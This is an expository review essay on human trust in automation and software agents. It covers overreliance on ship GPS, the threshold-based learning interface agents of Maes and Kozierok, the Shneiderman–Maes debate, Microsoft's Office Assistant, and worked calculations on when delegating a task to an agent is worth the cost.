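Doctors who click away warnings and officers who never compare their instruments have both stopped making a check that rarely finds anything. Suppose the GPS on a ship fails on one watch in 1,000, and comparing it with Loran-C once per watch takes two minutes. Officers will spend about 33 hours on comparisons for each failure they find. That is well worth it if a grounding costs $7 million. But an officer who keeps 300 watches a year has a 74% chance of finishing the year without seeing a failure, so the comparison will seem pointless to him.

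Lee and See's model, in which reliance depends on workload and effort as well as trust, allows for both too much reliance and too little. Rare errors give people little reason to lower their trust, and other duties make checking harder, as the flight simulator study showed. Frequent errors lower trust, and so do unexplained ones, as Dzindolet's experiments showed. The same person can therefore rely too much on an autopilot and too little on an alarm, without being trusting or distrustful by nature.

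Invisible operation is harder to fit in, because it has accompanied both overtrust and distrust. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers could not see their receiver failing and went on relying on it, while Zuboff's mill operators could not see their process and refused to rely on the controls. Perhaps people who can't see how a system is working keep the expectations they already have, because they lack evidence that would change their minds. The officers had found the equipment in good order at the start of the voyage, and nothing obvious contradicted that. The mill operators had just lost the cues they trusted most. If this is right, showing people how a system is working should reduce overtrust in some cases and distrust in others. But because this explanation fits either outcome, it is not yet much use for predicting which will occur unless someone first measures what people expect.

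### From students to professionals

Much of the experimental evidence comes from students operating simplified plants. Hoffman, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Trust in Automation*, warned against generalising from such participants and tasks to experts at work. Professionals have years of practice, colleagues to consult and reputations to lose. They also differ from one another. Zuboff found that operators with previous exposure to computers trusted automation more. Lee and See caution that findings from one culture may not hold in another, and cite a survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents in which the Americans were more trusting of people in general.

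The machines differ too. Sheridan notes that reliability matters far more than anything else for the mechanism that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, whereas a buyer may return a coffee maker because it is ugly. We won't necessarily learn much about trust in either machine from a trust rating for a simulated milk pump.

Experiments with students are better at showing that an effect can occur than at showing how common it is. If adding two tasks makes students miss failures they would otherwise catch, limited attention is a likely reason, and professionals probably miss failures for the same reason. The results from radiologists support this, since the most experienced followed wrong suggestions less often than beginners but still followed many. Professionals may also have long experience in their job but little with the automation they are using. The *Royal Majesty*'s master had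 been at sea for 32 years, but he and his three watch officers were serving on their first ship with an integrated bridge system.

Laboratory experiments may even make people look more vigilant than they are. An experimenter who has participants for an hour must make the automation fail several times to have anything to measure. A ship's officer may work for years before the automation fails, which leaves much more time to get out of the habit of checking it.

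Workplace evidence comes from real users facing real stakes, but the cases are a biased selection. Investigators study the ship that followed its GPS onto a shoal, but not the many that followed theirs safely into port, so accident reports can't show how often such reliance is a mistake. Override logs record every warning a doctor dismisses, but usually not whether the patient came to harm.

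## How did the first interface agents try to earn trust?

The autopilots, alarms and pump controllers in these studies worked the same way for everyone. In the early 1990s, Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok of the MIT Media Laboratory built programs, called interface agents, that learned how one person handled mail or meetings and then offered to do some of the work. The researchers didn't expect people to trust an agent straight away, so they designed each one to start with few abilities and take on more as its user gained confidence in it.

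### From direct manipulation to agents that act unasked

Most software at the time acted only when users told it to. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at objects on the screen, change them in small, reversible steps and see the result at once. A user who drags a message into a folder sees it move and can drag it back, and a message she forgets about stays where it is.

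In *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), Maes argued that this style would not suit the growing number of untrained computer users, because it requires the user to start every task and monitor every event. She proposed "indirect management" instead, a term from the computer scientist Alan Kay. Under this approach, the person and the program can both start an exchange, monitor events and carry out tasks, as a manager and a personal assistant do.

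*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) criticized both existing ways of building interface agents. One was to have users write the rules. Users of Oval could write rules for sorting their mail, but they had to notice that a rule would help, express it in an abstract language and update it when their habits changed. The other was to have specialists build in the knowledge, as in UCEgo, which advised people on the UNIX operating system. The specialists had to enter a great deal of knowledge by hand, could reuse little of it for other applications, and could not adapt it to each user.

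Maes and Kozierok wanted the agent to collect its own knowledge by watching the user. They expected this to work only where people repeat themselves a lot and different people repeat different things. Without regular habits, the agent would have nothing to learn, and if everyone filed mail the same way, a programmer could write the rules once for all of them.

### Learning from remembered examples

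The mail agent stored a description of each message together with what the user did with it. The description included the sender, the people copied in, keywords in the subject line and whether the user had replied. The calendar agent did the same for meetings. *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) lists 32 details for each situation, including any conflicting meetings and how full the user's week was.

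When a new situation arises, the agent looks for the most similar situations in its memory. It compares the new situation with each old one by giving every feature a distance, which is small if the old and new values have usually led to the same action. It multiplies each distance by a weight, which is large if the new value has been a good predictor of the user's action, and adds up the results to get the total distance between the two situations.

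Fleming and Cohen (1998), in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, give an example. A user files all messages from David Fleming in a folder called "David" and all messages about the hockey pool in one called "Hockey". Then David Fleming writes to her about the hockey pool. The agent gives the sender a weight of 0.90, the subject 0.88 and the date 0.01. An older message from the same sender with the subject "Habs" has a distance of 0 for the sender, 0.98 for the subject and 0.90 for the date. Its total distance is 0.98 × 0.88 + 0.90 × 0.01, or about 0.871. These are the four nearest messages:

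| Earlier message | Distance | Folder the user chose |
|---|---|---|
| David Fleming, "Habs" | 0.871 | David |
| David Fleming, "Hi" | 0.889 | David |
| Owen Barnhill, "Hockey pool" | 0.909 | Hockey |
| S. Fillmore, "Hockey pool" | 0.909 | Hockey |

The agent scores each possible action by summing 1/distance over the cases that support it. "David" scores 2.27 and "Hockey" 2.20, so the agent predicts "David".

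The agent then calculates how much confidence to place in the prediction:

C = [1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)] × (n₁ + n₂)/N.

N is the number of nearest cases that the agent consults, which was five in the calendar agent. n₁ is how many of these agree with the prediction and lie within a set maximum distance, and d₁ is the distance to the nearest case that agrees. n₂ and d₂ are the same quantities for cases that disagree, with n₂ counted as at least one. The part in square brackets is high when the agreeing cases are closer and more numerous than the disagreeing ones. The last part lowers confidence when few of the N cases are close enough to be relevant. If C comes out negative, the agent sets it to zero. (Maes and Kozierok wrote that this happens when d₁/n₁ is smaller than d₂/n₂, but they must have meant larger, or confidence would vanish just when the evidence was best.)

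Suppose N is 5, three cases agree, the nearest of them at a distance of 0.4, and one case disagrees at a distance of 0.9. The fifth case is too far away to count. Then

C = [1 − (0.4/3) / (0.9/1)] × 4/5 = 0.852 × 0.8 ≈ 0.68.

For the message about the hockey pool, with the four cases in the table, C is only about 0.04.

### The two thresholds

The agent compares its confidence with two thresholds that the user sets. Above the "tell-me" threshold, it suggests the action and waits for an answer. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and adds the action to a report that the user can read later. The table shows what an agent would do with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 if the nearest agreeing case is always at a distance of 0.4 and the nearest disagreeing case at 0.9.

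| The five nearest cases | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two agree, two disagree, one is too far away | 0.44 | The agent does nothing |
| Three agree, one disagrees, one is too far away | 0.68 | The agent suggests the action |
| Four agree, one disagrees | 0.89 | The agent acts |

The program is a decision aid at the tell-me threshold, because the user still decides, but at the do-it threshold she delegates the task to it. She can set different thresholds for different actions, and Maes and Kozierok suggested a higher do-it threshold for actions that are harder to reverse.

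A simple calculation supports this advice. Suppose the agent's prediction is right with probability *p*, checking a suggestion takes the user *s* seconds, and correcting a wrong action takes her *r* seconds. If the agent acts without asking, she spends an average of (1 − *p*)*r* seconds on corrections, so this saves time only if *p* is greater than 1 − *s*/*r*. If checking takes 5 seconds and finding a misfiled message takes 25, the agent should act when it is at least 80% likely to be right. If apologising for a wrongly declined meeting takes ten minutes, the threshold is over 99%. The user must also read the agent's report to notice a mistake. She may well stop reading it as her trust grows, since the operators in Muir and Moray's milk plant monitored automation less when they trusted it more.

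C is not a probability, so a new user can't tell how often the agent will be right when its confidence is 0.8. Kozierok and Maes planned to show each user a graph of the agent's past predictions, right and wrong, with its confidence in each. The user could then see, for example, that nearly all the mistakes had a confidence below 0.6, and set her thresholds accordingly. This is very close to what Muir meant by helping people perceive how trustworthy an aid is.

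Displaying confidence without such a record could do harm. In the experiment reported in *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994), when the machine displayed more confidence in a diagnosis, people were more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong, and looked at less of the other information.

### Explaining by pointing to the past

The agent keeps its examples instead of reducing them to rules, so it can explain a suggestion by showing the user earlier situations in which she did what it now suggests, and pointing out what they have in common with the present one. She doesn't need to learn a technical language to follow the explanation.

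The user also knows things about the past cases that the agent has no record of. Suppose the agent suggests declining a Friday seminar because she declined the last two. She remembers that she was abroad both times, so she can see why the suggestion is mistaken. If the agent had shown only a confidence of 0.7, she might have accepted the suggestion.

When the user rejects a prediction, the calendar agent also asks whether it gave too much or too little weight to the organiser, the other participants or the topic. If she says it gave the organiser too little, it raises that person's rating. She can also teach the mail agent directly by creating a message with only the sender filled in and dragging it into a folder, which shows the agent where to put everything from that person.

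Fleming and Cohen still expected people to find these agents hard to understand and trust, because the agents communicated too little. In the hockey example, the agent's confidence is so low that it would probably do nothing, and the user would have to notice that the message was still there. Fleming and Cohen proposed that the agent ask her instead. It would show both folders, with a reason for each, and then offer to turn her answer into a rule that she could read and edit. To keep the questions from becoming a nuisance, she would set a third threshold, called the "bother" threshold, and less pressing questions would wait in a box until she had time. Fleming and Cohen did not test whether people trusted such an agent more.

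A good explanation can also make users trust an aid too much, as it did with the students in Dzindolet's study. A past case shows the user where a suggestion came from, but not how often such suggestions are right.

### Letting competence and trust grow together

Maes and Kozierok thought it would probably be a mistake to give people a sophisticated, independent agent from the start. They credited this worry to Shneiderman, who had argued that such an agent would leave its user feeling a loss of control and understanding. An agent that learns from its user avoids this problem because it can do very little on the first day. Maes told *Wired* in 1995 that "trust has to be earned, and that always takes time." As the agent improves, the user has time to form an idea of how it makes decisions, and can hand over one kind of task after another, or none at all.

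Muir had similarly advised designers to let users divide tasks between themselves and an aid, but Maes and Kozierok seem to have arrived at the idea independently. Neither of their papers on the calendar agent cites Muir, and the 25 references in Maes's 1994 article don't include Muir, Moray or Sheridan. The idea of trust in these papers comes from comparing the agent to a human assistant. Allen Milewski and Steven Lewis brought Muir's work into agent design later in the decade.

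The suggestion stage also lets a distrustful user keep seeing how well the agent works, because she can compare its suggestions with her own choices before she lets it act. The milk plant's operators could no longer see how well the pump controller worked once they had switched it off. By the time the agent's user lowers the do-it threshold, she may have seen fifty predictions at no risk.

The drawback of starting small is that a learning agent makes most of its mistakes at the beginning, when errors are especially damaging to trust. The tell-me threshold helps by hiding the weakest early predictions. But if the user sets it too high, she sees few predictions and learns little about the agent.

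An agent's competence can also fall after users have come to trust it. Kozierok and Maes noted that university timetables change frequently, and they wanted users to be able to tell the agent which of their recent habits would soon be out of date. Otherwise, an agent that had learned a professor's teaching hours in the spring would keep declining meetings at those hours in the autumn, with high confidence. The professor should trust the agent less in September than in May, despite its excellent record up to then. Lee and See call this kind of adjustment temporal specificity.

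Maes's group sped up learning in a way that conflicts somewhat with the argument for gradual growth. In the 1994 article, agents learned from other people's agents as well as from their own users. MIT News described in 1995 how an agent could post a question on a bulletin board, ask other agents what they would do, and learn over time which of them gave good advice. This makes a new agent useful sooner, but the user has not watched it acquire these abilities. The agent also can't explain a prediction based on other agents' advice by pointing to something the user once did.

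### What the calendar agents showed

Kozierok and Maes tested their agents on an imaginary research group so they could run through several months of meetings quickly. The group included a professor, her director and six students, most of them based on real people. Each had a timetable, preferred hours and reasons for meeting some of the others. The researchers made up a series of invitations and decided how each person would respond. They then gave both to seven agents and recorded the agents' predictions.

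Each agent's first five predictions were essentially random. After that, mistakes became much rarer, and all seven agents came to predict mostly correctly. Confidence was high for most of the correct predictions and low for almost all of the wrong ones, as the two thresholds require. Twice, the agents also had to find a meeting time for the whole group. Both times they found one everybody could accept, although the second was less convenient for two people. The researchers checked the calendars by hand and found that no better time was available.

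Kozierok and Maes concluded that such agents can become more helpful and "can be trusted by their users". Their test with simulated users supports the claim about helpfulness, at least for people with consistent habits. Maes and Kozierok expected real people's inconsistencies to slow the agents down. The test did not measure trust, because the simulated users had no opinion of their agents and never chose a threshold. Nobody measured whether real users would trust their agents more as the agents improved, or whether they would trust an agent that became competent gradually more than one that was competent from the start. When Maes and Kozierok published in 1993, they had just begun trying the calendar agent on people in their own office.

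### Shneiderman against Maes

Shneiderman and Maes debated agents at two conferences in 1997. In the excerpts published as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), Shneiderman argued for giving people a better view of their information so they can do the work themselves. One of his examples plotted the ages of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland against the number of days it took to decide on a treatment plan. Odd lines of dots appeared, and his team suspected a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found that police in one county had arrested all the offenders in those lines on the same day for drug possession. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern a human eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

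Shneiderman, the critic of agents, was mainly concerned about responsibility. He thought people would take responsibility for what a computer did only if they felt in control of it, and for that they had to be able to predict it. He was the one who brought human factors research into the debate, citing Sheridan's field, supervisory control. In cockpits and nuclear control rooms, he said, operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to disengage it, even when it could help them in an emergency. He also objected to words like "intelligent" because they encourage people to hold the computer responsible when a programmer or an operator has made the mistake.

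Maes replied that better displays don't help people who have no time or wish to do a task. Even if her car had an ideal interface for engine repairs, she said, she would rather give up control over the details to a mechanic, provided the job was done reasonably well. She expected the same with computers, since the web was too large and changeable for anyone to keep track of, and its users had less and less training. One of her group's agents would sell a second-hand CD for its owner, who might tell it to ask $12, accept no less than $9 and take up to two months. The owner would have little reason to spend hours haggling over such a sum.

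She accepted that agents make mistakes and chose tasks in which mistakes do little harm. If an agent recommends a dull web page, the user loses only a few seconds. This addresses Shneiderman's point about cockpits only by avoiding settings like that. The approach is reasonable for a program that recommends films, but it gives users no reason to trust an agent that spends large sums or deletes files.

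Maes also agreed that people should be responsible for their agents, and didn't see why this was more of a problem for agents than for other software. Two years earlier she had been less sure. Rogers's *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* quotes her 1995 prediction that people would question who is responsible in cases such as an agent buying something its user doesn't want. Shneiderman's argument is stronger here, because holding users responsible for a purchase doesn't help them prevent it if they couldn't have predicted it.

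Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. During the debate, Alan Wexelblat took pictures with it, and almost all of them were out of focus. He didn't know that the camera focuses on whatever is in the middle of the frame, and he had let it focus on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for using it wrongly, and perhaps the manufacturer for giving no warning. Someone who knows where the camera focuses can take good pictures with it, so the story supports teaching people how an agent works at least as much as it supports doing without one.

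Maes and Shneiderman were closer by the end of their debate than its title suggests. Maes said that an agent always needs a good direct-manipulation interface beside it, and that users must be able to bypass the agent. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on software that adapts out of sight, as a car engine adjusts itself to the temperature and fuel mixture while the pedal still works as the driver expects. They still disagreed about how much people want to do for themselves, and Shneiderman closed by asking for tests with real users doing real tasks.

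### Agents with real users

A few such tests existed by the time Middleton surveyed the field in *Interface agents* (2001). Open Sesame!, which watched for repetitive actions and offered to automate them, made 129 suggestions, and users followed two. Middleton's explanation is that patterns of action from one situation did not carry over well to others. If so, most of the suggestions were bad, and what looks like extreme disuse was users rightly ignoring them.

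Eager, a similar agent for Apple's HyperCard program, also picked up small patterns that didn't matter, and its users felt a loss of control, as Shneiderman had warned. CAP, a calendar agent from Carnegie Mellon University, made predictions that were right between 31% and 60% of the time, with an average of 47%. If it had acted on them, it would have been wrong more than half the time. Its users found it easier to understand, though, because it turned what it had learned into rules they could read.

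MailCat helped people file their mail by suggesting folders. When it offered only one, it was right 60% to 80% of the time, but when it offered three and let the user pick, one of them was right 80% to 98% of the time. For filing, that improvement is worth a click. Middleton cautioned that user trials of agents followed no consistent method, so these figures can't be used to rank the agents against one another.

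### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Microsoft put an agent in front of far more people than any of these trials reached. The agent grew out of a research project called Lumière, which began in 1993. Eric Horvitz and his colleagues used a Bayesian network, a model that links causes to their likely signs by probabilities, to estimate what a user was trying to do and whether they needed help. Signs of needing help included searching through menus, pausing, and undoing recent actions. Their prototype for the spreadsheet program Excel offered help unasked when the estimated probability that the user needed it passed a threshold, much as Maes's agents did.

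The Lumière team also ran trials in which human experts played the part of the software. The experts watched a copy of the user's screen from another room and typed advice, which the user believed came from an experimental help system. The experts often struggled to work out what users were trying to do, and their bad advice did harm because users took it seriously. When a user tried a feature the expert had mentioned, the expert took this as a sign of having guessed right and gave more advice of the same kind. These users relied on the advice too much, the opposite of the problem the eventual product became known for.

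The Office Assistant, released with Office 97, was an animated character, by default a paperclip called Clippit. It used Bayesian methods to interpret typed questions, but Microsoft's product team used fairly simple rules to trigger unrequested tips, such as an offer of help when someone seemed to be writing a letter. Horvitz later wrote that the researchers had worried that these tips would distract people. The Assistant kept no lasting profile of its user and did not estimate the user's skill.

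Many people disliked the Assistant, but there is less evidence about why than its reputation suggests. In October 1998 the press reported that Microsoft's product managers had decided to drop Clippit because so many developers scorned it. Developers know their software well and need little help writing letters, so their opinion may not have been typical. Luke Swartz found in his Stanford thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip* (2003), that people's responses to such characters depended on how people labelled the characters, what the characters looked like and whether they behaved politely. Shneiderman had objected to human-like characters in general, and pointed out in the debate that Microsoft Bob, an earlier product with a "social interface", had failed. Maes agreed that the most successful agents so far had been nearly invisible.

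The Assistant's failure is weak evidence against Maes's approach because the Assistant used little of it. Her agents made no suggestions until they had collected enough similar cases from their own user, who set how confident they had to be. The Assistant offered tips from the first day, using the same rules for beginners and professional typists. Even when it correctly guessed that someone was writing a letter, its tips were no use to a person who already knew how to write one.

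Schiaffino and Amandi (2005) argued in *Personalizing user–agent interaction* that designers had concentrated on teaching agents what a user prefers within an application, and that agents should also learn how to interact with that user. One person may want to approve every change to her calendar, while another would rather find the occasional mistake than answer ten questions a day.

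## Does handing over a task need more trust than taking advice?

Maes and Kozierok compared their agents to human assistants but did not examine how well people use human assistants. Allen Milewski and Steven Lewis of AT&T examined this in *Delegating to Software Agents* (1997), a review that applied management research and Muir's account of trust to agent design. Delegating a task means giving someone else the authority to carry it out while remaining accountable for the result. The review offers proposals for software but reports no experiment.

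### Why managers delegate too little

Managers tend to delegate less than they should, according to the research that Milewski and Lewis reviewed. People will probably delegate even less to software agents, because a human subordinate can make sense of a vague request and notice when something looks odd, and the software of 1997 could do little of either.

Milewski and Lewis argued that most of the managers' reasons apply to software too. Delegating saves the work of doing a task, but it adds the work of judging whether the other party is competent, explaining what to do and monitoring progress. The person who delegates may also worry until the job is finished. Some reasons don't apply to software, such as a manager's embarrassment about giving a tedious task to someone else.

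Suppose a woman has to book trains and a hotel for a work trip. She can do it herself in 20 minutes. If she uses an agent, she needs 3 minutes to explain what she wants and 4 to check the bookings, and a failed booking takes her an hour to put right. If the agent fails in a share *f* of cases, the average cost of delegating in minutes is

3 + 4 + 60*f*.

This is less than 20 when *f* is below 13/60, or about 22%. If she believes that the agent fails 30% of the time, she expects delegation to take 25 minutes and books the trip herself. If the true rate is 5%, delegation would have taken 10 minutes, so she loses 10 minutes a trip through distrust. Overtrust can waste as much time. If she believes the rate is 5% but it is really 40%, she delegates, spends 31 minutes on average, and loses 11.

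The break-even failure rate depends on how good she is at the task. If she could book the trip in 10 minutes, delegating would save her time only if the agent failed less than 5% of the time. "It's quicker to do it myself" is therefore a better argument for an expert than for a beginner. Lee and See describe a study in which errors by a car's navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. In the familiar city, the drivers were confident of finding their own way.

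The same argument is weaker for tasks that recur. If the woman has to spend half an hour explaining her preferences to the agent, but only once, then at a failure rate of 5% the first booking takes her 37 minutes, 17 more than doing it by hand. Each later booking takes 7 minutes and saves 13, so she is ahead by the third trip, but she would never start if she considered only the trip at hand.

Worry also belongs in the calculation, though it is harder to express in minutes. If the woman would rather do ten minutes' extra work than wonder all evening whether she has a hotel room, she gains nothing by delegating, even to an agent that fails only 5% of the time. But doing the job herself may not spare her the worry either. Lee and See mention a driving study in which people with little trust in automated hazard signs and little confidence in themselves were in a double bind, which increased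 their workload.

### What Milewski and Lewis proposed

Because delegating too much also has drawbacks, Milewski and Lewis wanted designers to calibrate users' trust, not maximise it. This goal comes from Muir. Their proposals to make an agent's behaviour observable and to show users its track record also come, in substance, from Muir. Both help people perceive how trustworthy a machine is.

A track record lets people learn from bookings they did not make themselves, but only if they can believe it. Lee and See cite an experiment on warnings in which false alarms made people respond more slowly. Gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect, which suggests that even an inaccurate reputation can take the place of experience.

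Milewski and Lewis also recommended narrow, specialised agents, which are easier to judge. A user can predict an agent's next booking better after 40 successes if it only books trains than if those successes also include tax forms and birthday presents. Specialisation may also raise trust even when it isn't warranted. In research that Lee and See describe, people thought a television set that showed only news provided better content than one that showed all kinds of programmes. A designer could exploit this by calling an agent a specialist.

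Their remaining proposal was to give users controls before, during and after a task. The woman could set a spending limit before the agent starts, stop it if she sees it choosing an airport hotel, and review or cancel the bookings afterwards. Muir had wanted people to be able to divide tasks between themselves and a machine, but controls at every stage seem to come more from the comparison with management, since a manager gives instructions, checks on progress and reviews the result.

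A spending limit reduces the damage from a failure, and a progress display may reduce worry. But setting limits and watching progress take up time that the user was hoping to save.

### What changes when software acts

Muir wrote about decision aids, which leave the decision to the user. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. A designer can automate each of these to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. A travel program might search every timetable, rank the trains, recommend one, and leave the user to buy the ticket. If it also buys the ticket, it has taken over implementing the action.

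Parasuraman and colleagues offered the model as a basis for deciding what to automate and how much. Their main criterion was the effect on human performance, since automation changes people's work rather than just replacing it. They also considered how reliable the automation is and what harm its decisions and actions could cause. A single level of automation is therefore unlikely to be right for all four functions.

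Implementing the action is also the function that people can't observe without relying on it, as in Lee and See's pump controller example. The woman can read a recommended itinerary and ignore it, but she has to let the agent make a purchase to find out whether it will do so correctly.

Letting an untrusted agent act can be worthwhile as an experiment. Lee and See note that operators sometimes knowingly accept worse performance to learn how an automatic system behaves. Suppose the woman gives her estimate of 30% as much weight as a record of ten bookings with three failures. Four successes in a row would lower her estimate to three failures in fourteen, or 21%, which is just low enough for her to start delegating. By her own estimate, these trials will lose her at most 20 minutes in all compared with booking by hand. If the agent's true failure rate is 5%, she has an 81% chance of seeing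 four successes, and she then saves ten minutes on every trip.

The experiment can also mislead her, because an agent that fails 30% of the time has a 24% chance of getting through four bookings without a mistake. Advice allows a safer trial, and Maes's agents allowed this by making suggestions before they acted.

When a program acts for the user, its mistakes may also be expensive or impossible to undo. The table compares an agent that books the trip with a program that recommends an itinerary, which the user can approve with one click. It gives the highest failure rate at which each program saves her time. She again spends 3 minutes explaining the trip and 4 checking the result. If she rejects the recommendation, she books the trip by hand in 20 minutes.

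| Cost of putting a wrong booking right | Agent books, user checks afterwards | Program advises, user catches every error | Program advises, user misses one error in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 60 minutes | 22% | 65% | 54% |
| 600 minutes | 2% | 65% | 17% |

In the first row, repairing a mistake takes no more effort than doing the task, and the user can hand over the task as readily as she can take advice. In the rows below, she needs to be much surer of the agent than of the adviser. Delegation requires extra trust because of the effort of repairing mistakes, so a user may need no more trust in an agent that sorts files into folders than in one that suggests where to put them, provided she can easily move them back.

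The last column shows that advice is safer than delegation only if people examine it. When mistakes are very serious, missing one in ten lowers the tolerable failure rate from 65% to 17%. A user who approves every recommendation without reading it has in effect delegated the task, even if the program is described as an adviser.

She is accountable in both cases, but she gets a chance to say no only with the adviser. If the agent books a non-refundable hotel in the wrong town, her employer will expect her to explain it. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggested that people act more readily on distrust of a machine than on distrust of a human partner because they can't share responsibility with a machine. If so, people may be more cautious about delegating to software than the time at stake justifies.

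### Trust as the basis of delegation

The calculations so far have treated trust as an estimate of how often an agent fails. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) objected to this in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, partly in response to the economist Oliver Williamson, who had argued that talk of trust in business adds nothing to talk of calculated risk. They agreed that the word would be redundant if trust were only a probability. But they argued that people form the probability from beliefs about whoever they are relying on, and that those beliefs determine what people can do about a low estimate.

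In their theory, trust is "the mental counter-part of delegation". To delegate, a person must have a goal and believe that the other party can achieve it and will do so. She must also believe that she needs the other party, or is at least better off relying on it. If the other party has a mind, she needs further beliefs about its intentions, whether it will stick to them and whether it is confident of its own ability. The self-confidence that John Lee and Moray measured was instead the operator's confidence in himself.

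Castelfranchi and Falcone made the degree of trust a product:

trust = opportunity × ability × will do.

Each factor is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how sure the person is of the belief. "Opportunity" covers outside conditions, such as whether the railway's website is working. For someone with a mind, "will do" is the product of intention and persistence. A simple booking program has no intentions, but "will do" could stand for whether it finishes the job.

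If two booking agents always finish the job, but the first has an ability of 0.9 and an opportunity of 0.8 and the second has the reverse, trust is 0.72 for both. The first would benefit most from better access to the railway's data, and the second from better programming. Castelfranchi and Falcone added that people may treat the two cases differently even when the overall chance of success is the same, for example by refusing to rely on someone they consider incompetent while accepting the risk of bad luck.

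The formula assumes that the factors are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose half of all trips are easy, with ability and opportunity both at 1, and the other half are difficult, with both at 0.6. Each factor averages 0.8, so the formula gives 0.64, slightly below the agent's actual success rate of 0.68. A more serious problem is that the theory includes no method for measuring the beliefs, and the paper presents no data on whether people combine them by multiplication.

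A person may trust an agent in this sense and still decide not to delegate, since trust comes in degrees and the decision is yes or no. Castelfranchi and Falcone had already called trust a bet in *Principles of trust for MAS* (1998), a paper on systems of interacting agents. In the 2000 paper they described a limit on acceptable damage. Someone may reject a bet because the possible loss is intolerable, no matter how unlikely the loss or how large the gain. The woman might let an agent book train tickets that she can cancel but never give it her employer's credit card without a spending limit, even if her calculation favours doing so.

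### Too much caution after delegating

Distrust is usually easy to spot in a study of advice because people ignore the advice, but people who distrust an agent may still delegate to it and then supervise it too closely. Castelfranchi and Falcone listed several consequences of excessive distrust, which they called "over-diffidence". People miss good opportunities to delegate, wait for too much proof, check so often that they waste time and interfere with the work, and specify the task so tightly that the other party can't use its own competence or local knowledge.

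With an agent that fails on 5% of bookings, the woman saves time only if explaining and checking together take less than 17 minutes. If she writes a page of instructions and then looks up every train herself, her activity log will show every trip as delegated, although she gets no benefit. Counting how often people use an agent can therefore hide distrust.

Castelfranchi and Falcone's rule was to stop gathering evidence when more of it would not be worth the effort. Suppose the woman loses 60 minutes to a wrong booking if she finds it at once and 240 if she discovers it at the station. Checking then saves 180 minutes per failure. At a failure rate of 5%, it saves an average of 9 minutes a trip and is well worth the 4 it takes. At 2%, it saves only 3.6 minutes, so she would do slightly better not to check. Lee and See cite a similar argument by Moray that people who monitor automation imperfectly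 may be sensibly balancing the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure.

Users who trust a software agent too much may delegate to it when it is incompetent, fail to control it, or give it an open-ended task that requires choices it can't make well. "Book the 9.15 to Leeds" leaves little room for error, but "Arrange my trip to Leeds" requires the agent to decide what matters. A user whose trust comes from specific tasks has little evidence of how well the agent will handle open-ended ones.

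### Where the theory departs from Muir's

Muir wanted users' trust to be calibrated, so that it matched how trustworthy the aid was. Castelfranchi and Falcone thought that a person could judge an agent correctly and still be overconfident, by accepting too much risk. Suppose someone knows that a booking agent fails on three trips in ten, and uses it unchecked to get to a job interview. He is unwise even though his trust is well calibrated, and better information about the agent won't help him.

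They also viewed faith, the last stage of trust in Muir's theory, less favorably. They used the word for the part of trust that lacks good grounds, and considered too much of it irrational. In both uses, faith is belief that goes beyond the evidence, but Muir made more allowance for the fact that anyone who hands over a new kind of task has to do this to some extent.

Muir expected trust to begin with the machine's observed behaviour. Castelfranchi and Falcone named several other sources, including reasoning, stereotypes, reputation and what other people say. Their list fits the results of Muir's experiment with Moray better than her prediction. It also suits agents that act, because users must often decide whether to trust one before they have seen it do anything.

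Their theory depends more on motives than Muir's account of trust in machines does. They defined trust mainly as a set of beliefs about another mind, although they allowed that the trusted party need not have one. Castelfranchi and Falcone's later book, *Trust Theory* (2010), developed the account to cover institutions, technology and norms as well as individual beliefs. A user's beliefs about whether a booking agent is willing to do a task may really be about the company that built it and any commission that company earns from hotels.

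### Trust and perceived risk

In Andrew Patrick's model, from *Building Trustworthy Software Agents* (2002), trust and perceived risk separately affect whether people accept an agent. Trust makes acceptance more likely, and perceived risk makes it less likely. People may therefore accept an agent they hardly trust if little can go wrong, or reject one they trust a great deal if the possible loss is large enough. Patrick listed autonomy as one of the things that make an agent seem risky. He proposed the model for designers and did not test it experimentally.

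Lee and See also treat perceived risk as separate from trust, but their definition of trust already includes vulnerability, so risk enters their account twice. The two roles are compatible because trust is only at issue when there is some risk, and the size of that risk affects how much trust is enough.

Muir's remedies deal mostly with trust, and in her account someone who won't use a good machine probably needs a better idea of how good it is. Patrick's model allows another explanation. The woman may know that the agent fails on only 5% of trips and still refuse to use it because she can't afford to lose the price of a ticket. A refundable fare might change her mind without changing her opinion of the agent. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by holding an agent's accuracy constant, varying the cost of a mistake, and asking about trust separately from use.

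A small experiment with a language-model agent comes close to comparing advice with action. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use the agent for five tasks and rate it after each one on scales from 1 to 5. The students trusted the agent least (3.10) when it drafted and sent an email to a professor, and this was also the task where they most wanted to approve the action beforehand (4.65). They did not react the same way when the agent checked whether an assignment was ready to submit, although the researchers considered the stakes of that task higher. In that task, the agent only reported which file was the right one and whether anything was missing, and the student could verify the answer.

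Students also objected when the agent acted without first showing them what it would do, even if they rated the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". It suggests that people want a say in what an agent does as well as evidence that it is competent. But only one task in the study sent anything to another person, so we can't separate the effect of acting from the effect of writing to a professor. The study also asked only one question about trust, so we can't tell whether the students doubted the agent or disliked the risk, the distinction Patrick wanted to make.

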